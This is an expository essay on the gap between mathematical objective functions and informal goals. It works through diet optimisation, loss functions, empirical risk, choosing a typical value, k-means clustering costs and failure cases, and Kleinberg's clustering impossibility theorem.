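# Specifying objectives mathematically: the gap between formal objective functions and informal human goals

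## What an objective function is

An objective function is a rule that assigns a number to every candidate solution to a problem, which someone then tries to minimize or maximize. Airlines use objective functions to schedule crews, statisticians use them to fit lines through measurements, and technology companies use them to train language models. People have a goal in mind or state it in ordinary words, such as staffing flights cheaply or describing a trend. A computer works only with the function, so someone has to turn the goal into a function, and the two rarely match exactly.

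A specification is any explicit statement of what a system should do, such as a formula, a test, a dataset or a text. An objective function is one kind of specification. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers, argue that the usual design of machine learning algorithms forces designers to write down an objective that only approximates what they want. Such an objective is called a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what its designer wants. In image recognition, for example, the designer wants a program that classifies any image correctly, and the proxy is the number of images the program misclassifies in one labelled collection, which the system minimises. That proxy works well, and Rudner and Toner observe that many of the tasks on which machine learning had advanced most in the preceding decade had good-enough proxies.

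### The parts of an optimisation problem

*Convex Optimization*, by Boyd and Vandenberghe, illustrates the parts of an optimisation problem with a shopper who wants the cheapest healthy diet. The candidates are all possible shopping lists, each with a quantity (zero or more) of every food in the shop. The constraints are the minimum amounts of nutrients, such as iron and vitamin C, that a list must provide. The objective is the total price. An optimum is a list that meets every constraint and costs no more than any other list that does. If *x* stands for the quantities, *c* for the prices, *A* for the nutrients in each food and *b* for the daily requirements, the problem is to minimise *c*·*x* subject to *Ax* ≥ *b* and *x* ≥ 0.

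Constraints determine which options are acceptable, and the objective ranks those options. A shopping list that falls one per cent short on iron is rejected, however cheap it is, and a list with double the required iron ranks no higher for the surplus. Among lists that meet the requirements, the cheapest ranks first, even if it is cheaper by only a penny. A shopper who would accept slightly less iron for a much smaller bill has to move iron from the constraints into the objective and decide how much money a milligram is worth.

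An optimum may not exist. The constraints may contradict each other, so that no candidate satisfies them all. Or the objective may have no lowest value. For example, 1/*x* over the positive numbers gets arbitrarily close to 0 as *x* grows but never reaches it. Several candidates may also tie for best, in which case the function provides no basis for choosing between them.

The objective defines what counts as optimal, and an algorithm has to find it. Boyd and Vandenberghe describe this separation as "say what you want, not how to get it". For some problems, including the diet problem, standard algorithms reliably find a true optimum. For most others, including training neural networks, engineers use local methods, which start from a guess and move to better candidates nearby. According to Boyd and Vandenberghe, these methods give no information about how far the result is from the best one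 available. A result can therefore be disappointing because the search stopped at a poor candidate, or because the search succeeded but the objective gave a good score to something nobody wanted, and a better algorithm helps only in the first case.

### Loss, cost, reward and utility

Rudner and Toner treat "objective", "cost", "loss" and "reward" as roughly equivalent, except that designers maximise a reward and minimise the others. The direction is a convention, since maximising profit is the same as minimising negative profit, but the words carry different associations.

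"Loss" usually refers to a single prediction or decision, and "cost" to the total. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, takes the definition from decision theory, where a loss function gives the monetary or societal cost of taking a certain action when a certain outcome follows. The loss depends on both the action and the outcome, so leaving an umbrella at home has a small loss on a dry day and a larger one on a wet day.

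A reward is the number that a learning agent (a program that chooses one action after another) receives for what it does. The agent's task is to maximise the total over time, so an action that earns a high reward now may be a bad choice if it reduces later rewards. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) traces the mathematics to dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman formulated in 1954 for problems where a decision-maker observes something, acts and incurs a penalty at every step. Researchers realised only in the 1990s that reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that works with rewards, had been approximating the same method.

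A utility function is meant to rank outcomes as a given person or agent ranks them, so it can be wrong about their preferences. A loss function that an engineer picks for convenience may suit its purpose badly, but it doesn't describe anyone's preferences. Boyd and Vandenberghe list the model of a person as maximising expected utility among several "very crude models" that often work very well. A utility function can represent a person's goal only if the person's preferences are consistent enough.

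### Averaging a loss over data

Machine learning has a further difficulty, because the cases that matter are mostly ones nobody has seen yet. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* illustrates this with the task of guessing the sex of an abalone, a sea snail, from the number of rings on its shell. Each wrong guess has a loss of 1 and each right guess a loss of 0. In the book's population, the best rule is to guess male for up to eight rings and female for nine or more, though it is still often wrong because the number of rings is only weakly related to sex. Finding that rule exactly would require examining every snail in the population, and by then each snail's sex would already be known.

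The usual way round this appears in Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*. The *risk* of a prediction rule is its expected loss, meaning the average over all the cases that could arise, with each case weighted by its probability. Nobody knows those probabilities. So the learner minimises the *empirical risk* instead, which is the average loss over the *n* examples at hand:

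empirical risk = [L(y₁, f(x₁)) + L(y₂, f(x₂)) + … + L(yₙ, f(xₙ))] / n

Here f(x) is the prediction for an example, y is the right answer, and L is the loss. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) calls minimising the true risk "untenable" without complete information about the probabilities, and treats minimising the empirical risk as the practical problem. As *Advances in Machine Learning* (2025) notes, outside learning theory "loss function" often just means the empirical risk, so an engineer who says that the loss went down usually means this average.

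Empirical risk would be a proxy even if the loss were perfect. Vapnik assumes that the training examples and future cases are drawn independently from the same fixed distribution. Even when this holds, a rule with low empirical risk can do badly on future cases. If the set of available rules is flexible enough, it includes one that has in effect memorised the training examples and so has zero empirical risk. Vapnik measures flexibility by the largest number of points that the rules can divide into two classes in every possible way; for straight lines in a plane, that number is three. When there are few examples compared with this number, zero empirical risk does not guarantee a small error on new cases.

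His remedy was to change what the learner minimises by adding a term that grows with the learner's flexibility. A neural network that minimised only empirical risk misclassified 5.1% of postal digits. Methods based on the new principle reduced the same architecture's error rate to 4.1% and then 3.95%, compared with about 2.5% for people.

### One number for five

Suppose someone asks for a typical value of the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 90. The candidates are all the real numbers and there are no constraints, but the request does not specify an objective.

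One choice is squared error, the sum of the squared gaps between the summary *m* and each of the five numbers. Its slope with respect to *m* is −2 times the sum of the gaps (each number minus *m*), so it is lowest where the gaps above and below cancel. This happens at the mean, 100/5 = 20, where the squared error is 361 + 324 + 289 + 256 + 4,900 = 6,130, compared with 7,575 at *m* = 3.

Another choice is absolute error, which adds up the sizes of the gaps without squaring them. If *m* moves slightly to the right from 3, it gets further from three of the numbers (1, 2 and 3) and closer to the other two, so the total rises. Moving left raises it too. The best summary is therefore the median, 3, where the total is 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 87 = 91, compared with 140 at 20.

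A third person might care only about the worst miss, and that person's best answer is 45.5, halfway between the extremes.

| Summary | Sum of squared gaps | Sum of absolute gaps | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7,575 | **91** | 87 |
| 20 | **6,130** | 140 | 70 |
| 45.5 | 9,381.25 | 216.5 | **44.5** |

None of these answers is a mistake. The choice depends on who is asking, which the phrase "a typical value" leaves unspecified. The statistician David Hand gives the example of salaries at a firm. An employer who wants to know the wage bill needs the mean, because multiplying it by the number of employees gives the bill. A potential recruit wants the median, because she will very probably earn much less than the mean. If the five numbers are salaries in tens of thousands, the employer's figure is 200,000 and the recruit's is 30,000. In *Deconstructing Statistical Questions*, Hand (1994)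 counts translating a client's question into a statistical one among the most difficult parts of an analysis.

The choice of objective function can change which forecaster ranks best. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and scored three forecasters on them. A statistician, who knew the process behind the values, forecast the true mean each day. An optimist forecast 5 every day, and a pessimist forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lowest average squared error, at 5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. The pessimist had the lowest average absolute error, at 0.96, just below the statistician's 0.97. The pessimist also did best on absolute percentage error, which divides each miss by the actual value, and the optimist did best on relative error, which divides it by the forecast.

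The statistician knew enough to do well on all four measures, but she reported the mean, which is the best forecast only under squared error. When Gneiting let her know the loss in advance, she could adjust her forecasts to suit it, and nobody beat her on any of the four. Under absolute percentage error, the best forecast in this simulation was a number as close to zero as possible, which is useless as a forecast but can never be off by much more than 100%. The measure sounds sensible, though, and between 44% and 52% of respondents used it in three surveys of businesses and organisations that Gneiting cites, from 1995 to 2007.

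### What a function settles and a request leaves open

A person who asks for a typical value has perhaps two or three answers in mind and a rough sense of which answers would be silly. An objective function ranks every pair of candidates, including pairs that nobody has thought about. Under squared error, 0 and 40 are equally good summaries of the five numbers, because both give a total of 8,130. Hardly anyone asking for a typical value would have a view on that comparison, but whoever chose squared error has settled it. This is harmless for five numbers. It matters more when the candidates are too many or too strange for anyone to review beforehand, because the search may end at one that nobody considered.

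The function also fixes every trade-off. One miss of 10 counts as much as a hundred misses of 1 under squared error, but only as much as ten under absolute error. The 90 pulls the mean up so far because squared error gives large misses so much weight. If the 90 were 900, the mean would rise to 182, while the median would stay at 3. People seldom state trade-offs this precisely when they ask for something, and many would struggle to do so if pressed.

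Whatever the function omits has no effect on the ranking. Neither loss accounts for the possibility that the 90 is a typing error for 9, or for the fact that 20 is far from all five numbers. The diet problem omits taste, so a list of three foods, eaten every day for a year, beats a varied one if it meets the nutrient requirements and is a penny cheaper. A human shopper with the same instructions would probably add the missing condition without being told, but in an optimisation problem someone has to write it down.

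### Which changes to an objective matter

The numbers are partly arbitrary. Measuring the diet's price in pence instead of pounds, or adding a fixed delivery charge to every list, does not change which list is cheapest. More generally, as Boyd and Vandenberghe set out, any transformation that keeps the values in the same order leaves the same option optimal. Forecasters can therefore report the square root of the average squared error, because the same forecast minimises both.

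However, the transformation has to apply to the total. Squaring each gap before adding them up is a different operation, and it moved the best summary from 3 to 20.

When outcomes are uncertain, two objective functions that rank the outcomes in the same order can still favour different choices. Suppose one road always delays a driver by 50 minutes, while another causes no delay half the time and a 90-minute delay the other half, for an average of 45. A driver who minimises the expected delay takes the second road, and measuring in seconds doesn't change that (2,700 against 3,000). If the driver instead minimises the expected square of the delay in minutes, 0 is still better than 50 and 50 better than 90. But the first road now scores 2,500 and the second averages 4,050, so the driver should take the first.

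Squaring gave the long delay disproportionate weight. Boyd and Vandenberghe get a similar effect by minimising the expected cost plus a multiple of its variance (a measure of how widely the cost spreads around its average). The multiple sets how much extra average cost the decision-maker will accept to avoid risk. The variance on the second road is 2,025, so any multiple above about 0.0025 makes the driver take the first. An objective only has to put outcomes in the right order when they are certain, but the distances between the numbers also matter when outcomes are uncertain and the system minimises an average. A driver who asks for "the quickest way" hasn't specified those distances.

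## How k-means turns grouping into a cost, and when the lowest cost is the wrong grouping

A retailer may want to know what kinds of customer it has, and a biologist may want to sort thousands of cells into types. Both want a computer to group similar things, but neither has labelled examples for it to learn from. Statisticians call this task clustering and the groups clusters. Clustering is a good case for comparing an informal goal with a formal objective, because the goal is short and familiar and the objective function of the best-known method, k-means, fits on one line.

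Putting similar things together can conflict with keeping different things apart. Mourer, Lebbah and colleagues (2020) point out in *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* that A can resemble B, and B can resemble C, while A and C have little in common. In a row of paint samples running from white to black, each sample looks like its neighbours. Any division of the row separates two samples that look alike, and leaving the row undivided puts white together with black. Someone has to decide how much of one goal to give up for the other.

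MMiDS Textbook's *Clustering*, a chapter of a data-science course, starts with the goal of small distances within groups and large distances between them. It calls this goal "rather vague" and makes it precise with the k-means objective.

### The k-means cost

Each data point *x* is a list of numbers, such as a penguin's bill length and body mass. The candidates are the partitions of the data into *k* groups, meaning divisions in which every point lies in exactly one group and no group is empty. Each group *j* gets a centre μⱼ, and the cost of a partition is

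cost = Σⱼ Σₓ ‖x − μⱼ‖²

The outer sum runs over the *k* groups, and the inner sum over the points in group *j*. The double bars mean straight-line distance, so ‖x − μⱼ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the point and the centre in each coordinate.

The best centre for a group is its mean. The squared distance is a sum over coordinates, so we can choose each coordinate of the centre separately, and the mean minimises the squared error in each one. The MMiDS Textbook gives this separation as one reason for squaring. Without the square, the square root in the distance formula ties the coordinates together. Part of the objective therefore comes from mathematical convenience and not from anything the retailer or the biologist wanted.

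The formula contains only distances within groups, but distances between groups matter indirectly. An identity that Li and Cao (2026), in *The Condition-Number Principle for Prototype Clustering*, use in their proofs gives the price of merging two groups. If the groups have *a* and *b* points and their means are a distance *d* apart, merging them raises the cost by

ab/(a + b) × d²

For example, two single points 2 apart have a mean 1 away from each, so the cost of grouping them is 1 + 1 = 2, and the identity gives ½ × 4 = 2. The cost of merging two groups also depends on their sizes. The identity multiplies the squared distance by 250 for two groups of 500, but by less than 10 for a group of 10 and a group of 500, so keeping a small group separate lowers the cost much less.

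### Searching for the cheapest partition

The name "k-means" covers both an objective and an algorithm, and MIT's *Clustering* (2024), a set of lecture notes, takes care to keep them apart. The algorithm, also known as Lloyd's algorithm, works as follows:

1. Choose *k* starting centres.
2. Assign every point to its nearest centre.
3. Move every centre to the mean of its points.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no point changes group.

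This example uses the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 90 again, with *k* = 2 and starting centres at 1 and 2. The number 1 goes to the centre at 1 and the other four go to the centre at 2, at a cost of 7,749. The mean of those four is 24.75, and moving the centre there cuts the cost to about 5,679. Now 2, 3 and 4 are closer to 1 than to 24.75, so they switch groups, and the cost drops to about 4,272. The new means are 2.5 and 90. Moving the centres there cuts the cost to 5, and the next pass changes nothing.

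Neither step of k-means can raise the cost. Assigning a point to its nearest centre never increases its distance from its centre, and the mean is the centre that gives a fixed group the lowest cost. But the algorithm can stop at a partition whose cost is far above the minimum.

Consider four points at the corners of a rectangle, (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 3), with *k* = 2. Pairing the points that share a second coordinate puts each of them 1 away from its centre, for a cost of 4, the lowest possible. Pairing the points that share a first coordinate puts each of them 1.5 away, for a cost of 4 × 2.25 = 9. If the algorithm starts with centres at (0, 1.5) and (2, 1.5), every point is 1.5 from one centre and 2.5 from the other. The centres are already at the means of their points, so the algorithm stops at a cost of 9. If the rectangle were 30 high instead of 3, starting with centres at (0,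 15) and (2, 15) would end at a cost of 900, although the lowest possible cost would still be 4.

Practitioners guard against this by running the algorithm from many random starts and keeping the result with the lowest cost, or by using k-means++, a method for picking good starting centres. These precautions help but don't guarantee the lowest possible cost.

Checking every partition is feasible only for tiny datasets, since even 100 points can be divided into two groups in about 6 × 10²⁹ ways. *Near-Optimal Bounds for Parameterized Euclidean k-means* (2026) recounts that minimising the k-means cost is NP-hard even for points in a plane, if *k* can be large, and even for *k* = 2, if the points can have many coordinates. A fast method for every instance of an NP-hard problem would also solve many other problems that have resisted fast solutions for decades, and most computer scientists believe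 that no such method exists. The exact algorithm with the best known guaranteed running time dates from 1994, and its running time grows as n^(kd+1) for *n* points with *d* coordinates each. For 150 points with four coordinates and three groups, that expression is 150¹³, or about 2 × 10²⁸.

Theorists have made more progress on approximate solutions. *Spectral Dual Fitting for k-Means* (2026) presents a polynomial-time algorithm (one whose running time grows at a manageable rate as the input gets larger) that always finds a partition whose cost is at most about 3.694 times the minimum. The previous best guarantee was 5.83. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio below 1.17 unless NP-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time.

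### Choices built into the formula

Even a perfect search would leave the retailer with several decisions that nobody at the company made.

One is the choice of distance. The formula treats two customers as similar if the straight-line distance between them across all recorded variables is small, so a close match on income can make up for a gap in age. It has no way to mark a variable as irrelevant, so if someone adds house numbers to the data, they will affect the groups.

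The distance rule also restricts the shapes that groups can take. In an optimal partition, every point belongs with its nearest centre, so the boundary between two groups is a straight line halfway between their centres, or a flat surface when there are more than two variables. K-means can therefore never separate two groups that curl around each other into two clusters, even when the groups are obvious in a plot.

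Squaring the distances gives distant points extra weight, as it did for the 90 among the five numbers. The retailer's goal, "put similar customers together," doesn't specify whether a few very unusual customers should have that much influence.

The units also affect which grouping has the lowest cost. Suppose both coordinates of the rectangle are in metres, and someone converts only the first to centimetres. The points become (0, 0), (200, 0), (0, 3) and (200, 3). Pairing the points that share a second coordinate now has a cost of 4 × 100² = 40,000, while pairing those that share a first coordinate still has a cost of 9. The best grouping has changed even though the objects are the same. Multiplying the first coordinate by any number above 1.5 would also change it. Stretching both coordinates equally would not change the best grouping. Jon Kleinberg made this property one of three requirements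 that no clustering method can satisfy together.

The usual remedy is to standardise, which means subtracting each variable's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of its spread. The MMiDS Textbook standardises penguin measurements because body mass in grams runs into the thousands, while bill depth in millimetres is in the tens, so body mass would otherwise dominate the distances. But standardising is also a judgement about importance, because it gives every variable the same spread whether or not that variable has anything to do with the groups someone hopes to find. Standardising the four corners of the rectangle turns it into a square, where both pairings have a cost of 4, so the objective no longer provides a reason to choose one over the other.

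The formula needs a value of *k* before it can rank groupings, and the cost doesn't help in choosing one. As the MIT notes explain, the cost never rises when *k* increases, because an extra centre can only bring points closer to their nearest centre. With as many groups as points, every point is its own centre and the cost is zero, but that grouping is no use to the retailer. A wrong *k* can easily go unnoticed. In the textbook's plot of penguins' bill depth against body mass, the grouping with *k* = 2 looks convincing, but biologists had sorted the same birds into three species. With *k* = 3, the groups match the species well, though not perfectly.

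Finally, k-means puts every point in exactly one group. A customer who buys for a family on weekdays and for a restaurant at weekends is assigned to one type or the other. A customer exactly halfway between two centres is assigned just as firmly as one in the middle of a dense cluster. Even a record that is an error is assigned to a group, because the formula has no option to leave a point out.

### Telling a failed search from a wrong objective

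When a grouping looks wrong and the intended one is known, comparing their costs shows whether the search or the objective is at fault. If the intended grouping has a lower cost than the algorithm's answer, the search failed. If its cost is higher, the objective is at fault, and more searching won't produce the intended grouping except by luck. In the rectangle example, someone who wanted the points paired by their first coordinate would be happy with the run that got stuck at a cost of 9, but a better optimiser would return a lower-cost grouping instead.

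Usually nobody knows the intended grouping, so analysts check how stable the clustering is. Mourer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of instability. "Jumping" happens when the algorithm reaches different local optima on different runs, mostly because of its starting centres, and it indicates a problem with the search. "Jittering" happens when points near a boundary switch clusters after a small change in the data, which suggests that the boundary cuts through a crowded region.

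K-means can give a stable answer that is still wrong. Mourer and colleagues give the example of three clumps, two of them closer to each other than to the third. With *k* = 2 and a reasonable amount of data, k-means merges the two close clumps every time. This happens because the objective has one clear minimum, which puts the data in two groups instead of three.

### A small group next to a large one

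Li and Cao construct a case in which the number of groups is right and the search finds the lowest-cost grouping, but that grouping is not the intended one. They place a small group at position 0 on a line and a much larger group around position *L*, with half of its points at *L* − *D* and half at *L* + *D*. For example, the small group might have 10 points and each half of the large group 500, with *D* = 1. The intended grouping keeps the 10 points by themselves. With *k* = 2, the only serious alternative splits the large group in half and adds the 10 points to the nearer half.

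There are three clumps and only two centres, so two of the clumps have to share. The halves of the large group are 2 apart, and by the merging identity, putting them together costs 250 × 2² = 1,000, wherever the large group is. Putting the small group together with the nearer half costs (10 × 500)/510 × (L − 1)². At *L* = 5, that is about 157. (Li and Cao simplify by leaving the shared centre at the nearer half, which gives 160. The true mean is at 3.92.)

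The lowest-cost partition at *L* = 5 therefore splits the large group in half, even though the small group is twice as far from the nearer half as the two halves are from each other. This puts 500 of the 1,010 points in the wrong cluster. As *L* grows, the squared distance eventually makes up for the small group's size. The two costs are equal at about *L* = 11.1, and at *L* = 12 the intended grouping has the lower cost, 1,000 compared with 1,186.

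Absolute distance gives a different result. Keeping the large group together still has a cost of 1,000, since each of its 1,000 points is 1 away from the middle. But the best centre for the small group and the nearer half is now the median, which is where the 500 points are, so only the 10 stray points add to the cost, each by its distance of *L* − 1. At *L* = 12, the total is 110, so splitting the large group has the lower cost.

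| Distance in the cost | *L* | Intended grouping | Large group split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 5 | 1,000 | **157** |
| Squared | 12 | **1,000** | 1,186 |
| Absolute | 5 | 1,000 | **40** |
| Absolute | 12 | 1,000 | **110** |

If the cost used absolute distance, the small group would get its own centre only if the large group were centred more than 101 away.

Whether the split is a mistake depends on what the 10 points are. If they are patients with a rare disease, a method that scatters them among the healthy fails a doctor who wanted to find them. If they are readings from a faulty sensor, the two dense halves of the large group are the real structure, and giving one of only two centres to the faulty readings would waste it. Absolute distance is therefore better for an analyst with faulty readings and worse for one looking for a rare disease. The data are identical in both cases, so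 they cannot determine which objective to use.

Li and Cao similarly recommend squared distance when group sizes are very unequal and the groups are compact, and absolute distance or another robust loss when outliers stretch the groups. They also consider the Huber loss, which grows with the square of short distances but only in proportion to long ones, and suggest switching between the two at a distance about equal to the gap between groups.

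### When a low cost is evidence of the right grouping

In the same work, Li and Cao address the more general problem of whether a partition returned by an algorithm, with a cost close to the minimum, is also close to the intended one. They start from a reference grouping with a fixed anchor point for each group. *D* is now the largest distance from any point to its own anchor. The margin γ is the distance between the two closest anchors minus 2*D*. It equals the gap between those two groups if each fills a ball of radius *D* around its anchor.

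Their condition number compares the spread of the groups with the penalty for a mistake. It is the loss at distance *D* divided by the smallest possible increase in loss when a point's distance grows by γ. This equals (D/γ)² for squared distance and D/γ for absolute distance. The condition number is small when the groups are compact and far apart.

The main theorem says that the share of misplaced points is at most about

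condition number × (algorithm's gap + reference gap)

plus a term for how far the centres have shifted from their anchors. The algorithm's gap is the fraction by which its cost exceeds the minimum, and the reference gap is the fraction by which the reference grouping's own cost exceeds the minimum. A better algorithm can shrink only its own gap. If the intended grouping is expensive to begin with, the reference gap remains even after an exact solver has found the optimum.

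At *L* = 5, for example, the margin is 5 − 2 = 3, so the condition number is 1/9, which looks safe. But the intended grouping has more than six times the minimum cost. The theorem also requires every centre to shift by less than the margin, and in the lowest-cost partition the small group's centre is 3.92 from its anchor. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply, even though the two groups are compact and far apart. An analyst who doesn't know the intended grouping cannot measure the reference gap directly, but Li and Cao propose a diagnostic that uses observable distances and costs to give a cautious certificate.

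For two groups, they also prove how much separation is enough. If *c* is the smaller group's share of the data, squared distance always recovers the intended grouping when the distance between anchors, divided by *D*, exceeds 2 + 2/√c. With 10 points out of 1,010, this threshold is about 22, twice the 11.1 at which the example actually switches. For absolute distance on a line, the threshold is 2 + 1/c, which gives 103 here, close to the actual value of 101. As the smaller group shrinks, the required separation grows much faster under absolute distance than under squared distance.

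These results also show that an approximation guarantee is of limited use to someone who cares about the groups. At *L* = 12, splitting the large group gives a cost only 1.19 times the minimum. An algorithm guaranteed to stay within 3.694 times the minimum could therefore return that split, which misplaces half of the points.

### Exact optima compared with given labels

A constructed example shows that the lowest-cost grouping can be the wrong one, but not how often this happens with ordinary data. In *Ground truth clustering is not the optimum clustering*, Absalom Bautista, Hrga and colleagues (2025) compared the lowest-cost grouping with the one supplied with the data, for 12 real and 12 artificial datasets. They used an exact solver, SOS-SDP, which raises a lower bound on the cost while searching for lower-cost groupings. When the bound meets the cost of the best grouping found, that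 grouping is proven optimal, so any disagreement with the supplied labels cannot be due to a failed search.

The method works only for small datasets. The number of points times the number of groups had to be below about 1,000, and a few larger cases took more than a week on a machine with two 24-core processors.

Measuring agreement between two groupings takes some care. As *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?* (2026) explains, the number that an algorithm gives to a cluster is arbitrary, so one cannot simply count matching labels. One of the measures in the study, the adjusted Rand index, looks at pairs of points instead. It counts the pairs on which the two groupings agree, either because both put the two points together or because both keep them apart. It then corrects for chance:

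adjusted Rand index = (share of pairs that agree − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

Identical groupings score 1, and random groupings score about 0. The two pairings of the rectangle's corners agree on only two of the six pairs of points, the diagonal ones, which both keep apart. Random groupings of the same sizes would agree on 3⅓ pairs on average. As fractions of the six pairs, these are 0.333 and 0.556, so the index is (0.333 − 0.556)/(1 − 0.556) = −0.5.

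The table gives the results for five of the datasets, with *k* set to the number of groups in the given labels.

| Dataset | What the labels record | Cost of given labels | Lowest cost | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | Species of 150 flowers | 89.4 | 78.9 | 0.73 |
| haberman | Five-year survival of 306 patients after breast cancer surgery | 53,123.2 | 30,507.0 | 0.00 |
| sonar | Whether each of 208 sonar echoes came from rock or metal | 351.6 | 280.5 | 0.01 |
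| 3-spiral | Which of three spirals each of 312 points lies on | 30,109.4 | 12,286.9 | −0.01 |
| gaussians1 | Which of two compact clouds each of 100 points belongs to | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.00 |

On gaussians1, minimising the cost reproduces the labels exactly. On iris, grouping by species has a cost 13% above the minimum, and the lowest-cost grouping is similar to the species but not identical. On the other three datasets, the lowest-cost grouping agrees with the labels no better than a random partition would. Across all 24 datasets, the index was above 0.7 on five and below 0.1 on seven. Absalom Bautista and colleagues conclude that the lowest-cost grouping comes close to the given labels when the groups are well-separated and roughly elliptical, which is consistent with the straight boundaries the formula produces.

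They also computed three scores that analysts often use to judge a clustering or choose *k* without labels. The silhouette score, for example, compares each point's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the nearest other group. Among values of *k* within two of the number of groups in the labels, each score was best at the labelled number on at most five of the 12 real datasets and at most five of the 12 artificial ones.

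The lowest-cost partitions usually score better than the given labels on these measures. This is only weak evidence for the partitions, because the measures use the same straight-line distance as the cost. On 3-spiral, the labels follow the visible curves and have a silhouette score of 0.00, while the k-means optimum cuts across the curves and scores 0.36.

Some of the disagreement may come from the units of measurement rather than the k-means objective. The lowest cost for a dataset of 178 wines is about 2.37 million, which puts a typical wine roughly 115 units from its centre. This suggests that the measurements were not standardised, so variables with large values would have contributed most of the distance. The index for the wines was 0.37, but it could have been quite different with other scaling.

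### Whether the labels are a fair standard

A more serious problem is that the labels may not describe the true clusters. *A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms* (2019) objects that researchers often take datasets built for classification and treat the classes as the true clusters. A class label records something about each individual, while a cluster depends on how individuals relate to each other. One class may form two distant clumps, or two classes may share one dense clump, and a method that finds the visible clumps then scores poorly. Christian Hennig, a statistician, argues in *What are the true clusters?* (2015) that it may be unreasonable to expect a good clustering method to find such classes. *On the Use of Relative Validity Indices for Comparing Clustering Approaches* (2024) notes that a partition that agrees poorly with the labels is not necessarily a poor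 one, and that some datasets may need several labellings to capture all their natural groupings.

The objection is strongest for haberman and sonar. The haberman data record only each patient's age, year of operation and number of affected lymph nodes. Survival depends on much else, so we can learn little from an index of zero about whether the optimum groups patients sensibly by those three variables. But the index does show that a hospital could not separate survivors from non-survivors by minimising this cost. Even if k-means is a good way to find compact groups, the hospital may need a different kind of grouping.

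It is much weaker for 3-spiral. Those points lie in a plane, and their labels follow three curves that anyone can see in a plot, with no outside information. Hennig would add that a "truth" based on what readers see in a picture has no formal definition either. That is a fair criticism of the dataset as a scientific benchmark, but if the goal is to recover the groups that people see, the picture is the right standard, and the k-means optimum does not match it.

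Absalom Bautista and colleagues accept that class labels need careful handling, and note that the people who assigned them may have used information missing from the data. They also suggest that there is most likely no mathematical distance under which the given labels would be the optimum. Taken literally, this is too strong, because one could add the labels to the data as extra coordinates, scaled to outweigh everything else, and the given grouping would then have the lowest cost. But that requires knowing every label in advance. The claim is more plausible for distances that use only the original measurements. If two patients have the same age, year of operation and number of affected nodes, and only one of them survives, no distance based on those three numbers can separate them.

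## Can one clustering objective be right for every purpose?

In the row of paint samples, keeping similar things together conflicted with keeping different things apart. Shai Ben-David (2018), in *Clustering - What Both Theoreticians and Practitioners are Doing Wrong*, attributes this conflict to a mismatch between two relations. If A shares a cluster with B, and B with C, then A shares one with C, but similarity is not transitive in this way. Ben-David gives the example of points along a long line and calls the conflict "the simplest clustering impossibility theorem".

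Other objectives resolve the conflict differently from k-means. To find out whether any single objective is the best compromise for every dataset, we have to say what any sensible clustering method should do, without assuming a particular objective.

### Kleinberg's three requirements

*An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (Kleinberg, 2002) borrowed an approach from mathematical economics, where theorists list simple properties that a solution should have and then work out which solutions are possible. Kleinberg defined a clustering function as any rule *f* that takes the distances between two or more points and returns a partition of the points. The distances must be positive and the same in both directions. He proposed three requirements for such a function.

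*Scale-invariance* means that multiplying all distances by the same positive number α does not change the partition, so f(α·d) = f(d). If a method groups two shops that are 1 km apart and leaves out a third that is 5 km from both, it must produce the same grouping when the distances are 1,000 and 5,000.

*Richness* means that for every partition of the points, some set of distances makes *f* return it. With three points, a rich function can return all five partitions: all together, all separate, and the three that pair two points and leave the other alone.

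*Consistency* requires the answer to stay the same when the distances change in ways that seem to favour it. Suppose *f* returns the partition Γ for the distances *d*. If the new distances *d′* are no larger than *d* within each cluster of Γ, and no smaller between clusters, then *f* must return Γ for *d′* too. For example, if the two grouped shops move to 500 m apart and the third moves 8 km away, the grouping must not change.

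Kleinberg's theorem is that no clustering function satisfies all three requirements.

### Why the requirements clash

*On the Discrepancy Between Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms and k-Means Clustering Algorithm Behavior* (Kłopotek and Kłopotek, 2017) gives a short argument that no clustering function *f* on three or more points can satisfy scale-invariance, consistency and richness together. Suppose *f* is scale-invariant and consistent, and puts all the points in one cluster for some set of distances. We can multiply those distances until the smallest is larger than any distance in some other dataset with the same number of points. *f* still returns one cluster because it is scale-invariant. Every distance is inside that cluster, so consistency lets us shrink each one separately to match the other dataset without changing the result. Since the other dataset was arbitrary, *f* always returns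 one cluster, which violates richness.

This might suggest that the only problem is the partition with everything in one cluster, which few people want anyway. Kleinberg's own proof shows that the conflict is wider. It uses *forcing pairs*. Two numbers (a, b), with *a* smaller than *b*, are a forcing pair for a partition if *f* returns that partition whenever all distances within its clusters are at most *a* and all distances between them are at least *b*. The proof goes as follows:

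1. If *f* is consistent, every partition it can return has a forcing pair. Take some distances for which *f* returns the partition. Choose *a* no larger than the smallest distance within a cluster, and *b* no smaller than the largest distance between clusters. Any distances that meet the two limits can only have shrunk within clusters and grown between them, so *f* returns the same partition.
2. Suppose *f* can return both a coarse partition and a finer one that splits some of its clusters. For five points, let the coarse partition be {A, B, C, D} and {E}, with forcing pair (2, 10), and the fine one {A, B}, {C, D} and {E}, with forcing pair (1, 4).
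3. Put A and B 0.4 apart, and C and D 0.4 apart. Set the other distances among these four points to 2, and the distance from E to each of them to 10. No distance within a coarse cluster exceeds 2, and every distance between coarse clusters is 10, so *f* returns the coarse partition.
4. Double all the distances, to 0.8, 4 and 20. Now no distance within a fine cluster exceeds 1, and every distance between fine clusters is at least 4, so *f* returns the fine partition.
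5. By scale-invariance, doubling the distances cannot change the answer, so *f* cannot be able to return both partitions.

Other forcing pairs need other numbers, but suitable ones always exist, because the distances within the fine clusters can be as small as necessary.

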